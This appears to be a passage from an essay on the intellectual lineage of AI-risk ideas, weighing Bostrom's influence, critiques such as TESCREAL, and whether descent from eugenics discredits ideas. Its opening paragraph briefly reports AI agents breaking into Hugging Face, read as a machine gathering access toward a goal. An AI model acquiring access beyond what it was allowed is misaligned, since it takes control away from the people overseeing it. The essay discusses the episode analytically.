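The origin of an idea has a more lasting effect when it shapes what people think to investigate. Evidence can only support a hypothesis that somebody has proposed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, readers of Bostrom recognised a machine gathering access in pursuit of a goal. The episode fits equally well with a more ordinary explanation, that companies under pressure run dangerous tests carelessly, which would call for inspectors and fines as much as for research on machine goals. It is also relevant to Butler's worry that people will hand over control gradually because each step benefits them. Someone who had only the first hypothesis in mind would count the whole episode as evidence for it.

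The lineage has also shaped values. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, it would be a catastrophe if humans never became posthuman. Trade unionists or disability campaigners studying the dangers of AI would probably have started with other losses. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says it takes long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent regulation.

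Srinivasan thinks the real point of a genealogy is often to ask what an idea does and whose power it serves. Such questions are partly testable. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI and human extinction. The headlines made readers more worried about extinction but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. This is good evidence against the fear that talk of extinction crowds out public concern about present harms. The experiments did not cover funders and legislators, whose money and time are more limited.

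A narrow range of hypotheses is a reason to add others while keeping the existing ones. In 2000, very few people outside this lineage were studying how to control a superhuman machine, so without it such research might have been delayed until those machines seemed close.

### The critics' ancestors

If descent from eugenics discredited an idea, it would also discredit statistical methods that the idea's critics use. *Legacies of Eugenics* (Turda, 2022) places eugenics at the meeting point of evolutionary ideas with statistics, demography, anthropology and psychology. Galton developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Ronald Fisher, a pioneer of modern statistics whom Prospect names among celebrated scientists whose views have attracted controversy, was also a committed eugenicist. Gebru is known for her work on algorithmic bias, a field in which researchers use statistics to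 show that a system treats some groups worse than others. Whether their results are correct depends on the data, not on what Galton and Fisher believed.

Social reformers have the same problem. The Pensive Quill (2025) quotes the British reformer Havelock Ellis, who wrote in 1916 that the most radically sympathetic man arranges "that the beggar shall not be born". Many of his contemporaries on the left agreed, but few people conclude from this that welfare states are a mistake.

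Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they were very critical of transhumanism when they first encountered it in the mid-2000s. They later spent years as a longtermist before turning against the movement. A former member knows the literature well but may be too harsh on old colleagues, so readers still have to check the quotations.

Torres has also called for lower birth rates. Eugenicists were among the early leaders of the modern campaign to reduce them, including Frederick Osborn, who led both the American Eugenics Society and, for a time, the Population Council in New York. Torres need not have taken anything from Osborn, and the case for smaller families depends on how they would affect parents, children and the climate.
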